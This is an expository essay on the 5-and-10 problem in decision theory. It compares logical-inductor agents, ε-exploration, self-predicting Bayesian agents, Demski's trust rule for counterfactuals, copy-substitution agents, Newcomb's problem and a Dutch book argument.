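### A market that never tests its bets

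Another difficulty is that standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own code should already know its action. *Logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, avoids this assumption. It simulates a market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell bets on such statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and traders who bet badly lose their money to those who bet well.

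Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that an agent built on this method can still take the five. The agent repeatedly chooses between the two bills, and its payoff is the amount on the bill it takes. Each time, it takes the bill with the higher market estimate of expected payoff, conditional on taking that bill. The first obstacle is that the agent never observes what it would have received from the actions it does not take.

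Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and spends it all on *conditional contracts*, which are bets that are void if their condition does not come true. It bets that if the agent takes the five, the payoff will be 5, and that if the agent takes the ten, the payoff will be very low. No other trader has enough money to move the contracts' prices much, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bet about the five is correct and its bet about the ten is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in every later round.

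This shows that the method allows a logical inductor that takes the five, not that every logical inductor does. A commenter asked whether such a rich trader was representative of the underlying difficulty. The reply was that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case, and that problems found this way probably correspond to real ones, though this is a hard question. According to another comment, the two-bill case has a direct fix. If the market gives probability 1 to everything already proved and respects the rules of logic, the agent will take the ten, because it is easy to prove what each bill pays. But the fix does not help in worlds where the agent cannot prove the payoffs and has to generalise from experience, which are the worlds people want logical induction for.

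The reader who asked about the rich trader also suggested adding traders who bet that the agent might take either action, so that the market always gives each bill at least a small probability. This would not make the rich trader lose money, because its contract on the ten is void whenever the agent takes the five, however likely the ten had seemed. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten.

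### Taking each action now and then

Under *ε-exploration*, the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, regardless of the payoff it expects, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With ε at 1%, it takes the ten in about 10 of every 1,000 rounds, even if the market prices the ten as worthless. Each time, the rich trader loses its bet on the ten. Garrabrant reports that an agent of this kind, which uses a pseudorandom program to decide when to explore, learns to take the ten in all but a fraction ε of the rounds.

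The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew it was not exploring in this round, it could treat the earlier trials as a different kind of case and learn nothing from them. To keep exploration unpredictable, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of which one it will take. This is the chicken rule, triggered by a high probability instead of a proof.

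The obvious problem with exploration is that some actions are disastrous. If an agent takes each available action with a probability of one in a thousand, and faces ten thousand decisions that each include a ruinous option, it will take a ruinous option about ten times. Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that the agent can now take the ten for two different reasons, either because it expects the most from it or because the exploration clause requires it. The results can differ depending on the reason, and when the agent would not normally choose an action, it learns only what happens when it takes that action to explore.

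To see how, let the world pay the amount on the bill plus a larger reward for being predicted to take the five. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore. Say that the reward is $100 times the probability that the predictor gives to the five, and that ε is 1%. The payoffs are then:

| What the agent usually does | Payoff when it takes the five | Payoff when it takes the ten |
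|---|---|---|
| takes the five | 5 + 99 = $104 | 10 + 99 = $109 |
| takes the ten | 5 + 1 = $6 | 10 + 1 = $11 |

An agent that usually takes the five gets $104 in most rounds. Occasionally it explores by taking the ten and gets $109, because the predictor still expected the five. It learns that the ten pays $5 more and switches to usually taking it. The predictor learns about the new habit, and the agent now gets $11 in most rounds. When it explores by taking the five, it gets only $6, so it does not switch back.

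Each trial correctly shows what happens when the agent unexpectedly takes the other bill. But if the agent took the five deliberately and regularly, the predictor would come to expect this and the agent would get $104. Substitution counterfactuals fail in the same way in Newcomb's problem. By Slepnev's test, a program that always takes the five does far better here than the exploring agent. The agent would avoid this failure if the predictor could foresee each exploration, because a trial of the five would then bring the full reward and the agent would learn to take the five.

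Garrabrant finds the same failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma, when the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. Suppose both start by cooperating. The opponent cannot foresee a random defection, so it cooperates in that round and the agent profits. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too. The agent never connects the two changes, because in every trial the opponent's move was independent of the agent's.

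Demski and Garrabrant describe a job interview with a similar structure. The applicant wants to be a security guard and, like everyone in this world, sometimes explores by acting at random. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone too honest to steal. The interviewer may fail to predict a single random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off, so the applicant finds that stealing is profitable. But an applicant who stole routinely would look untrustworthy and not get the job.

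### Letting the small probability shrink to zero

An agent could avoid losses from exploring by giving each action a small probability without ever taking the ones that look bad. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Such an agent keeps a list of possible universes, each including the agent itself, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. To value an action, the agent treats it as evidence about which universe it is in and works out what would then follow. When it looks for the best plan, it ignores its own forecast of which action it will take.

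This leaves an action's value undefined if the agent gives the action probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent must give every sequence of actions and observations positive probability. They note that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

That makes the values defined, but not necessarily reasonable. Take an agent that considers only two universes. In one, it takes the five and gets $5. In the other, it takes either bill at random and gets $0, $5 or $10 at random. Taking the ten would rule out the first universe, so the agent values the ten at $5, the average payoff in the second, whatever the ten really paid. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study consider far more universes, and under suitable assumptions their predictions converge to the truth. But this guarantee covers only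 what actually happens, including what the agent does. Meulemans and colleagues also describe how an agent of the more usual kind, which does not count itself as part of its environment, can wrongly believe that any departure from its habits would be catastrophic, and never find out because it never departs from them.

In the long run, even a self-predicting agent may become certain of its own action, and the small probabilities it gave to other actions disappear. Meulemans and colleagues then define the missing values as limits. They take a series of predictions that approach the agent's final prediction while still giving every action some probability, and assign each action the value it approaches along that series.

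The limit depends on which series one picks. Suppose the agent's final prediction is that it takes the five and gets $5. One series assigns this outcome a probability of 1 − ε and assigns the remaining ε to "takes the ten and gets $0". Another assigns the remaining ε to "takes the ten and gets $10". Both series approach the same final prediction as ε shrinks to zero. But given that the agent takes the ten, it gets $0 in the first series and $10 in the second for every positive ε, so these are also the limits. With the first series, the agent expects more money from taking the five, and nothing it observes will contradict its belief about the ten.

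Meulemans and colleagues use this freedom to justify cooperation between two copies of an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their series, the remaining probability goes to the case in which both copies defect, so each copy expects that if it defects, the other will too. If the remaining probability went to the case in which only one copy defects, that copy would expect the other to cooperate.

For their main standard of objectively good behaviour, they use a separate distribution, q, which comes from outside the agent. A designer might supply it, or it might reflect a natural process such as the sharing of genes among relatives. Wherever the actual universe gives an action probability zero, the agent evaluates that action by q. What would follow from taking the ten then depends on a separate assumption, which somebody has to get right, rather than on the agent's forecast of its own behaviour.

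## Declaring counterfactual conclusions true, and why the agent then takes ten

Meulemans and colleagues use a distribution from outside the agent, but a simpler repair lets the agent choose using only counterfactual conditionals, a ▷ u. Such a conditional does not become true merely because the agent won't do a. But ordinary logic doesn't connect it to what actually happens either, so we have to state the connection explicitly.

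### The trust rule

A single axiom, the *trust rule*, is enough:

(a ▷ u) ∧ a → u

The letter a stands for "the agent does a", and u for a statement about the payoff. If a ▷ u holds and the agent does a, then u is true. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* contains the same axiom, written C(A|B) ∧ B → A, where C(A|B) means "if B were the case, A would be the case". Demski does not name the axiom. "Trust rule" is a description of it, because an agent that acts on a forecast can rely on that forecast. The axiom also makes forecasts testable, because the agent can take an action and see whether the predicted result follows.

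The counterfactuals of Stalnaker and Lewis obey this rule too, because if a counterfactual's first part is true in the actual world, that world is the closest one in which it is true. Stalnaker and Lewis derive the rule from their definition of the conditional, while Demski takes the conditional as basic and adopts the rule as an axiom.

A reader of Demski's post asked whether a counterfactual probability, a number for how strongly one expects A if B were the case, would be more natural than the sentence C(A|B). Demski had been leaning the same way and saw only one important difference, which is that a sentence can be part of a longer sentence. The trust rule is one such longer sentence. The corresponding rule for an agent with numerical forecasts is that, after taking an action and seeing the payoff, it must change its forecast for that action to match.

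The agent also needs some ▷ sentences to start from. In the two-bill world it can get them by substitution:

```
A():
    for each bill a:
        put a in place of the call A() in the code of U
        run the altered program and call its output u
        record "a ▷ U = u"
    return the bill with the highest recorded u
```

The world program returns 5 when the call is replaced with 5, and 10 when it is replaced with 10. The agent records 5 ▷ U = 5 and 10 ▷ U = 10, and returns 10. Since "10 ▷ U = 10" and "A = 10" are both true, the trust rule implies that U = 10. The rule doesn't apply to "5 ▷ U = 5", because "A = 5" is false. If a programmer swapped the two payoffs in U, the recorded sentences would change and the agent would return 5.

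We don't need to stipulate the rule in this world, because PA can prove it if we read "a ▷ U = u" as "the altered program returns u". If the agent returns a, then replacing the call with a doesn't change the run, so U returns whatever the altered program returns. This reading also shows that the rule is safe to add to PA, because we could translate any proof of a contradiction that uses the rule into one in PA itself, line by line. The stipulation matters more when the agent gets its forecasts from experience or from somebody else and has no proof that they are right.

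### Where the argument from Löb's theorem stops

The derivation of the spurious sentence P, (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0), began with the line □P → A = 5, which is no longer available. Even if PA did prove P, the new agent would still run the two altered programs, get 5 and 10, and take the ten, because it never uses a sentence such as "A = 10 → U = 0".

PA can't prove □P → P by any other route. By running the agent and the world, PA proves that A = 10 and U = 10, so it proves that P is false. If it also proved □P → P, then by Löb's theorem it would prove P, and PA would be inconsistent.

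Demski finds the error at the same step in a related puzzle, Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put, but if it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose the agent acts on proofs, follows the chicken rule, and proves "I cross → I get −10". If it still crossed, it must have proved either that it would not cross or that crossing has a high payoff. Either proof would make PA inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves it and never crosses.

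An agent with separate counterfactuals may still expect 10 from crossing, whatever it has proved about the material conditional. If it crosses for that reason, its crossing is not a sign that PA is inconsistent. One could imagine a troll that blows up the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski answers that the agent would then have no safe way to cross, so staying put would not be foolish.

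A commenter on the post objected to the argument's first step, saying that if PA is consistent, we may not suppose that it proves crossing is bad, because this contradicts what we already know. The reply was that a proof may start from any supposition. For example, we can suppose A, then suppose not-A, and use the contradiction to show that A implies its double negation. Likewise, we can ask what the agent would do if P had a proof without claiming that it has one.

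So far the agent has had an easy time, because it runs the altered worlds and no proof can influence it. Many agents could not run their world and would have to derive their forecasts. Take Demski and Garrabrant's program again, which takes the five if it finds a proof in favour of the five and otherwise takes the ten, but let it search for proofs of ▷ sentences. It searches in a theory T, which consists of PA, the trust rule, and the two forecasts that substitution gives. The spurious sentence is now:

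Q = (5 ▷ U = 5) ∧ (10 ▷ U = 0)

Here □ stands for provability in T. The first line of the old derivation, □Q → A = 5, still holds, because if Q has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the five. The old derivation then went from "A = 5" to "A = 10 → U = 0", because a material conditional with a false first part is true. No axiom of T gives "10 ▷ U = 0" in this way. Without it, T cannot go from "A = 5" to Q, so it has no □Q → Q to which Löb's theorem could apply.

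T has no other proof of Q. Under the substitution reading, all its axioms are true, and "10 ▷ U = 0" is false because the altered program returns 10. The search therefore finds no proof that favours the five, and the agent takes the ten. Slepnev's malicious program, which supplied valid but misleading proofs, could not mislead this agent either, because T contains no valid proof of a false forecast.

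### An agent that knows it will take the ten

PA can prove that the agent with the altered programs takes the ten, and the agent can find this proof before it acts. Knowing this was dangerous for the agents that choose by material conditionals, because PA proves "A = 5 → U = 1,000,000" from "A ≠ 5".

The new agent can prove the same sentence without harm. It still has 5 ▷ U = 5, and nothing it has proved about the ten gives it a reason to change this. "I will take the ten" and "if I took the five, I would get 5" do not conflict, because the trust rule yields a conclusion from the second only if the agent takes the five.

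The agent therefore needs no chicken rule to stop it from knowing its action in advance, and it never has to take a bill at random. Demski leaves out both on purpose, so that agents in the theory that contains the axiom always take the action that looks counterfactually best. They may still experiment when the information is valuable enough to justify it, but nothing forces them to press a button that might destroy the world. In the discussion below the post, Demski says that a value counts as counterfactual if it is still well defined for an action the agent knows it will not take. A conditional probability is not well defined for such an action. Demski says the need for values that are is a fundamental reason why this line of research uses counterfactuals.

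### Why the rule must not run the other way

By ordinary logic, the trust rule is equivalent to

(a ▷ u) → (a → u)

The rule lets us infer the material conditional a → u from the counterfactual a ▷ u. Adding the reverse, (a → u) → (a ▷ u), would make the two equivalent. Every counterfactual about a bill the agent does not take would then be true, because a → u is true whenever a is false. The reverse can still look as reasonable as the rule, because it seems that an agent that has proved that taking the ten leads to 0 should expect 0 from the ten.

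The derivation then goes through for the agent that searches for proofs in T. With the reverse rule added to T, it runs:

1. □Q → A = 5. If Q has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. 5 ▷ U = 5. Substitution gives this.
3. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0). A material conditional with a false first part is true.
4. (A = 10 → U = 0) → (10 ▷ U = 0). This is the reverse rule.
5. A = 5 → Q. Lines 2, 3 and 4 supply the two halves of Q.
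6. □Q → Q. This combines lines 1 and 5.
7. Q. This follows from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof of Q and takes the five. The correct forecast, 10 ▷ U = 10, is still among its axioms, but it does not prevent this. Together with 10 ▷ U = 0 and the trust rule, it implies only that the agent does not take the ten, which is true.

Demski likewise warns that in Troll Bridge, the constraints on counterfactuals must be weak enough that a proof that crossing is bad can't stop the agent from crossing. This departs from ordinary conditional probability, usually defined as P(u | a) = P(u ∧ a) / P(a), which does have to respect such proofs. Once someone proves "A = 10 → U = 0", the combination "A = 10 and U = 10" gets probability zero, and so does a payoff of 10 given that the agent takes the ten. The proof also makes a conditional bet on "U = 10, given A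 = 10" worthless, because a trader makes that bet by betting on both together and hedging against the agent's not taking the ten.

Demski would like a market to offer basic conditional bets, which traders do not build from other bets and which do not have to follow such proofs. The market could then keep rating crossing as good if crossing never ends badly in practice. Philosophers have already stopped using the formula as a definition, partly so that they can condition on events of probability zero. But as far as Demski has seen, they still keep it whenever P(a) is above zero, and Demski's proposal would drop it there too. The post does not construct such a market, and Demski suspects that it would still need the chicken rule.

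A weaker rule for inferring counterfactuals from facts, a ∧ u → (a ▷ u), holds in the logics of Stalnaker and Lewis and is harmless here because it applies only to the action the agent actually takes. In the derivation, it would give 5 ▷ U = 5 if the agent takes the five, but it could not give 10 ▷ U = 0.

Letting the agent carry everything it has proved into every supposition, because a theorem is true no matter what the agent does, looks more innocent than the reverse rule but is just as harmful. An agent that has proved "A = 10" then gets 5 ▷ A = 10. It surely also has 5 ▷ A = 5, so under the supposition that it takes the five, it both takes the ten and does not. If it may reason logically under a supposition, it can conclude anything about taking the five, including that doing so is worth a million dollars. For this reason, Demski cautions against adding too many assumptions of basic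 logic, since they bring back the problem for agents that know their own actions.

### Why this is not the rule "whatever I prove is true"

An agent that declares its counterfactual conclusions true may seem to be asserting that its own reasoning is sound, which Löb's theorem strictly limits. No consistent theory of this kind can contain the rule □X → X for every sentence X, where □X means that the theory itself proves X.

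Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief run into this difficulty, and sets out a proof of the theorem that makes clear what it depends on. Suppose that a theory proves □X → X. With the coding of sentences as numbers, we can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then X". In slightly shortened form, the proof then goes:

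1. S ↔ (□S → X). This is how we constructed S.
2. □S → □X. If S is provable, so is "□S → X". But if S is provable, the theory can also prove that it is, which gives □S. Together these two give a proof of X.
3. □S → X. This combines line 2 with □X → X.
4. S. By line 1, S is equivalent to line 3.
5. □S. Line 4 completes a proof of S, and the theory can verify this.
6. X. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

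The proof uses four things: a self-referential sentence such as S, a rule that allows "if-then" reasoning inside the box, the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable, and a rule that allows a box in front of anything one has proved. Ahrenbach points out that the most common logic of knowledge has the last three and also contains the axiom "if I know X, then X is true". If its language can also express self-reference, the agent knows every sentence, true or false. Ahrenbach thinks that excluding self-referential sentences would make the logic unfit for anything that reasons as people do.

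The trust rule does not contain the provability operator □. Substituting 0 = 1 for u gives (a ▷ 0 = 1) ∧ a → 0 = 1, which means only that "a ▷ 0 = 1" is false if the agent does a. Nothing follows from this about what PA can prove, so the rule does not imply that the theory is consistent.

The two rules become more alike if ▷ can precede any sentence, as in Demski's version of the axiom. An agent that has proved "A = 10" can then use the trust rule to derive (10 ▷ X) → X for every X. This has the form of the forbidden rule, with "10 ▷" in place of the box. If "10 ▷" also satisfied the other conditions in Ahrenbach's proof, the theory would be inconsistent. Those conditions are one answer to Demski's open question about which further axioms would force an inconsistency. This inconsistency does not arise for an agent that uses ▷ only before statements of the form "U = u", because the sentence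 S does not have that form. Such statements are all an agent needs to choose between two bills.

### What the rule supplies and what substitution supplies

Let f(a) be the payoff the agent forecasts for bill a, and let b be the bill with the highest forecast. The agent takes b, and by the trust rule it gets f(b), which is at least f(10). So if the forecast for the ten is correct, the agent gets at least $10, and it can only get that much by taking the ten.

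This argument uses no separate assumption about the five. If the agent forecast a million dollars for the five, it would take the five and get $5, and the trust rule would be false. The rule therefore excludes forecasts that overrate the bill the agent takes. But it allows the agent to underrate the ten. A forecast of 0 for the ten is compatible with the rule as long as the agent takes the five and never tests that forecast, so the correct forecast for the ten has to come from something other than the trust rule.

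Declaring a forecast true also doesn't change the actual payoff. If a designer gave the agent the axiom 5 ▷ U = 1,000,000 along with the trust rule, the agent would take the five, and its theory would prove that it does by following the computation. The theory would then prove U = 1,000,000 by the rule and U = 5 from the code of the world. It would be inconsistent, and the agent would still receive only five dollars.

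Demski compares constraints of this kind with the axioms of probability. The axioms require the probability of not-A to be one minus the probability of A, but no one can use them alone to find out how likely it is to rain, and whoever first worked them out was right to leave that question aside. Demski thinks researchers have looked too hard for the one correct procedure for logical counterfactuals, when they could have allowed a wide range of counterfactuals and looked for the few constraints that any rational set must satisfy. Demski calls the theory with little more than the trust rule "Permissive CDT" (CDT is causal decision theory), but rejects it as too permissive for reasons involving Newcomb's problem.

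With the two bills, substitution supplies what the rule leaves out, because the amounts are written in the code of the world. LessWrong describes the 5-and-10 problem as how to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals. Substitution falls well short of such a theory, since it only answers what a given program would return with a different value at a given place. But it does avoid the backward reasoning that misled the earlier agents.

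*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that shows the difference. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent, and action 2 yields 5. The misleading short proof there relied on inferring something about the agent's search from its action. If we replace the call to the agent with 1, the program no longer contains that search, so the inference can't be made. The altered program returns 10 if PA is consistent, as we would expect.

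The agent still has to work out what the altered program returns. PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that accepts only PA proofs would have no forecast for action 1. An agent that takes the consistency of PA as an extra axiom, or just thinks it very likely, forecasts about 10 for action 1, takes it and gets 10.

A harder test is the world where the chicken rule failed, in which the ten is worthless if PA proves "A ≠ 10". This world's program contains the agent twice, once where it runs the agent and once inside the sentence that PA might prove.

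Suppose an agent with a halting oracle replaces only the call that the world runs. It forecasts 0 for the ten if PA proves A ≠ 10, and 10 if PA does not. So if PA proves A ≠ 10, the agent takes the five, and A ≠ 10 is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10, and the agent takes the five. It does so without using a material conditional or violating the trust rule.

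If the agent also replaces itself inside the quoted sentence, the altered world checks whether PA proves 10 ≠ 10. If PA is consistent, it does not, so the agent forecasts 10 and takes the ten. The real world checks whether PA proves A ≠ 10. The agent refuses the ten only if PA is inconsistent, so a proof of A ≠ 10 would give a proof that PA is inconsistent. A sound theory has no such proof, so the world returns 10, as the agent forecast.

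In this last case, the trust rule adds something PA cannot prove, namely that if the forecast is 10 and the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 10. To prove this, PA would have to show that if it is consistent, it remains consistent when we add its own consistency as an axiom. The enlarged theory would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. The claim about the payoff is still true, and an agent that adopts the trust rule as an axiom can use it.

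### Copies that simply take the bill

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes making the substitution in the agent instead of the world. The agent numbers its decisions. At each decision, it considers, for each action, a copy of itself that is identical except that the copy immediately takes that action at this decision. If the agent can prove that one copy has the highest expected utility, it does what that copy does.

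To write this down for the two bills, let the world take an agent as its input, so that U(X) is the payoff when program X does the choosing:

```
U(X):
    return whatever X returns

A():
    let C5 be the copy of A that takes the five here
    let C10 be the copy of A that takes the ten here
    for some time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "U(C5) = x ∧ U(C10) = y"
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
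    otherwise: return 10
```

This is Demski and Garrabrant's program without the conditionals. It is still biased towards proofs in favour of the five, but no such proofs exist. C10 is a program that actually returns 10, so "U(C10) = 0" is a false statement about a short computation, and it stays false even if the agent takes the five. The copies serve the same purpose as the ▷ sentences, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails for the same reason as it did for Q.

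The copies must be defined more carefully when an agent makes several decisions that affect each other. Suppose it chooses between five and ten twice, and receives $5 if it chooses five both times, $10 if it chooses ten both times, and nothing if its choices differ. At the first choice, it considers a copy that is bound to say five, and must work out what this copy will do at the second choice. If the copy reasoned about the original agent, each choice would depend on the other, and the calculation could not start.

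A programmer can avoid this by having each copy reason about itself. The copy bound to five at the first choice then compares two further copies, both of which have already said five. One says five again and gets $5, and the other says ten and gets nothing, so the copy says five and gets $5. The copy bound to ten gets $10 in the same way, so the agent says ten.

At the second choice the agent goes through the same steps and says ten again. It forecasts $5 for saying five, which is odd, because an agent that has just said ten would get nothing for saying five. The forecast is right for an agent that had been bound from the start to say five at the second choice, and had taken this into account at the first. The method doesn't distinguish between choosing an action now and having been committed to it all along, though in this game that doesn't lose the agent any money.

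A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explained why the derivation fails for copies and pointed out a drawback. The theory in which the agent searches for proofs no longer uses the agent's source code to evaluate its options. In the commenter's view, the method works by bringing back a "cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else, so the agent is again outside its world, as Alexei is outside his video game. Another commenter asked how an agent embedded in its surroundings in a more complicated way could work out what a different agent would get in its place. The two-bill world depends on the agent at a single, clearly marked place, so swapping in a copy is easy. If other parts of the world resemble the agent or predict it, someone has to decide which of them should change along with the copy.

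### Dividing the work between two subagents

We can also picture the agent as three parts. One subagent works out what the agent gets if it takes the five, another works out what it gets if it takes the ten, and a chooser compares their reports. The agent takes the ten if these parts are related in the right way, and the trust rule and substitution together describe much of that relation.

Each subagent has to treat its own supposition as settled and disregard what the chooser will do. If the subagent for the ten learns that the chooser will take the five, and reasons with the material conditional, it can report any number and be correct. The subagent for the five can make a subtler mistake. It might reason that the chooser would take the five only if the other report were lower than its own, and conclude that the ten must be worth less than $5. This is the money-optimizer argument again,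 divided between two reasoners. It does no harm as long as the subagent for the five reports only on the five, because the chooser gets its figure for the ten from the other subagent.

The chooser accepts the reports as given and acts on the one with the higher amount. The trust rule requires that report to be true. If the subagent for the ten reads the amount from the world's code and reports $10, the chooser takes the ten and gets $10.

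*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust differently. It considers agents at single moments of decision, and one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. This kind of trust would not be enough here, because a chooser could trust its subagents in this sense and still take the five. If the subagent for the ten reported $0 and the chooser believed it, the chooser would see no reason to modify that subagent.

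## What the trust rule leaves open when the agent knows its situation

A chooser that believes a false report about the ten takes the five, and so does a single agent with the forecasts 5 ▷ U = 5 and 10 ▷ U = 0. The agent could take the five a thousand times without breaking the trust rule or testing its forecast for the ten.

An agent could correct that forecast by reading the payoffs in the world's code. But if it has to learn payoffs from experience, it must take the ten to find out what the ten pays, and the forecast gives it a reason not to take it.

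### When an experiment is worth its cost

Demski's remedy in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is to let the agent experiment whenever the information is worth more than the payoff lost by experimenting. An agent that cares about its total payoff over many rounds will sometimes accept a loss now to do better in later rounds.

Suppose the agent thinks the ten pays nothing with probability 99% and $10 with probability 1%, and that a single trial would show which is true. Trying the ten yields $0.10 on average, which is $4.90 less than the five. If the ten pays $10, the agent gains an extra $5 in every later round. Before the trial, the expected gain is therefore 1% of $5, or $0.05, per later round. This outweighs the $4.90 loss if more than 98 rounds remain after the trial.

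An agent that is certain that taking the ten pays nothing expects to learn nothing from trying it, so it never tries, however many rounds remain. Experimenting also doesn't help an agent that chooses only once, as in the original problem.

Fear of a disaster can have the same effect as certainty. Suppose the agent also thinks there is a 1% chance that taking the ten ends the game for good. That would cost it $5 in every later round, an expected loss of five cents per round, which cancels the five cents per round it expected to gain. The agent then never tries the ten, even if the danger is imaginary.

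For this reason, Demski expects that any proof that such agents learn the true payoffs will have to assume something about traps, meaning actions with catastrophic results. A weak version of the theorem would assume that the world contains no traps and that the agent is nearly certain of this from the start. A stronger version would assume nothing about the agent's initial beliefs and would show that only belief in traps keeps a patient agent from exploring enough. The theorem would also require good feedback, such as a visible reward after each round, and a world unlike Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on what somebody predicted the agent would do. Nobody had yet proved such a theorem when Demski listed these conditions.

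A human supervisor could make up for some of this by warning the agent about traps or correcting its forecasts for actions it doesn't take. Demski would want the supervisor to concentrate on forecasts that look very wrong, to avoid having to comment on every action the agent rejects.

### Two consistent ways to forecast in Newcomb's problem

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only for an agent that will leave the other $1,000 behind, is never wrong, and that the agent knows this. The trust rule then allows two quite different sets of forecasts, and excludes a third:

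| Forecast for the closed box alone | Forecast for both boxes | What the agent takes | What it gets | Trust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | both boxes | $1,000 | obeyed |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | the closed box | $1,000,000 | obeyed |
| $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both boxes | $1,000 | broken |

The agent that forecasts $0 for the closed box knows it will take both boxes, so it knows the closed box is empty. When it supposes that it takes only the closed box, it still treats the box as empty. The agent that forecasts $1,000,000 supposes that the prediction changes with the action. Both agents get what they forecast for the action they take, so the rule doesn't determine whether the prediction should change. It rules out only an agent that expects to get both the $1,000,000 and the extra $1,000.

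Many philosophers would not call this a gap, because they think taking both boxes is right. They hold *causal decision theory*, which values an action by what it causes, and the action comes too late to change what is in the box. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* gives the simplest argument for this view. Taking both boxes is guaranteed to bring $1,000 more than taking one, and you should not choose an act if you can identify another that you know would leave you better off. Arif Ahmed replies, in a book the post discusses, that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences of acts, where causal decision theory appears to violate it.

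Demski's Permissive CDT leaves the question to the agent. Any axioms it adds to the trust rule must be weak enough that an agent may still take both boxes.

One might hope that an agent that plays repeatedly would find out which forecasts serve it better. Demski examines this with a market of traders, as in logical induction, and suspects that it would not. Demski uses boxes of $1 and $10, but the argument is the same with the usual amounts. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. Some traders hold the contents of the box fixed and forecast:

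closed box ▷ 1,000,000 × p
both boxes ▷ 1,000 + 1,000,000 × p

Other traders assume the prediction will match the agent's action, so they forecast 1,000,000 for taking only the closed box and 1,000 for taking both. If the market is sure which action the agent will take, the two groups agree about that action, and the round doesn't favor either group. If p is one half, the traders who hold the contents fixed forecast 500,000 for the closed box and 501,000 for both. Their forecast is wrong whichever action the agent takes, so it looks as if they must lose money.

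But suppose these traders control most of the money in the market, and the agent takes only the closed box and finds the million. They conclude that the box was full and that the agent would have received $1,001,000 by taking both, so the market price of that forecast rises. The other traders had bet that taking both would yield $1,000, and they may lose on that bet what they gained on the closed box. No later observation will correct the price, because the agent never took both boxes.

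Ordinary conditional bets would have avoided this, because a bet on taking both boxes is refunded if the agent takes one. In the 5-and-10 problem, such refunds kept the rich trader from losing money on a false forecast about the ten, but in Newcomb's problem, traders with correct forecasts lose money because there are no refunds.

A commenter doubted that the traders who hold the contents fixed could set the price of the untaken action, since a range of prices might balance purchases and sales. Demski replied that the post proves nothing on this point and only records a failed attempt to show that these traders would lose their influence. Sam Eisenstat, who developed many of these ideas with Demski, at one point defended the stubborn market as reasonable, because the agent might suspect that the predictor fills the box only when the agent is experimenting, and no experiment could show otherwise.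 Demski worries that a learner that can always explain away its experiments in this way might not learn to take the ten either.

### Bets that exploit a difference in expectations

Demski rejects the permissive theory largely because of a *Dutch book*, a series of bets, each of which an agent accepts even though together they are certain to lose it money. In this argument, an agent can have two different expectations for the same action. Its conditional expectation, which it uses to value bets in advance, is the average payoff in the cases where it takes the action. Its counterfactual expectation, which it uses to choose, is the payoff it thinks it would get if it took the action.

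An agent in Newcomb's problem might be unsure what it will do and give each choice a probability of one half. Its expected payoff conditional on taking only the closed box is $1,000,000. But if it holds the contents of the box fixed when it supposes an action, its counterfactual expectation for taking only the closed box is $500,000. A bookmaker can exploit the difference in two steps.

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet for $2. If the agent takes only the closed box, it receives $1 for every $1,000 by which its payoff exceeds $500,000, or pays at the same rate if the payoff falls short. If it takes both boxes, the bet is void. The agent expects to take the closed box half the time and to receive $500 when it does, so it values the bet at $250 and buys it.
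2. As part of the choice itself, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $1. If the agent considers taking only the closed box, it now thinks the box is as likely to be empty as full, so the bet is as likely to cost $500 as to pay it and is worth nothing on average. If the agent considers taking both, the bet is void. Either way, it prefers to sell.

The agent has paid $2 for a bet and sold it for $1, so it loses $1 whichever boxes it takes. The same construction works for any action a with positive probability whose counterfactual expectation c(a) differs from its conditional expectation e(a). The bet is worth P(a) × |c(a) − e(a)| in advance and nothing at the moment of choice. The bookmaker needs to know only P(a), c(a) and e(a), which the agent also knows.

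The agent makes no new observation between buying the bet and selling it, and it sells whatever action it considers. An agent that can foresee that it will want to sell in every case should not buy the bet. This counts against the defense that the agent learns something between the two steps because it treats an action as settled when considering it.

Buying the bet might also change what the agent does later. The stakes in the example are already a thousandth of the difference in payoffs, and the bookmaker can reduce them further until they matter less than anything else in the decision. The general assumption in Dutch books is that the bets don't affect the rest of the situation.

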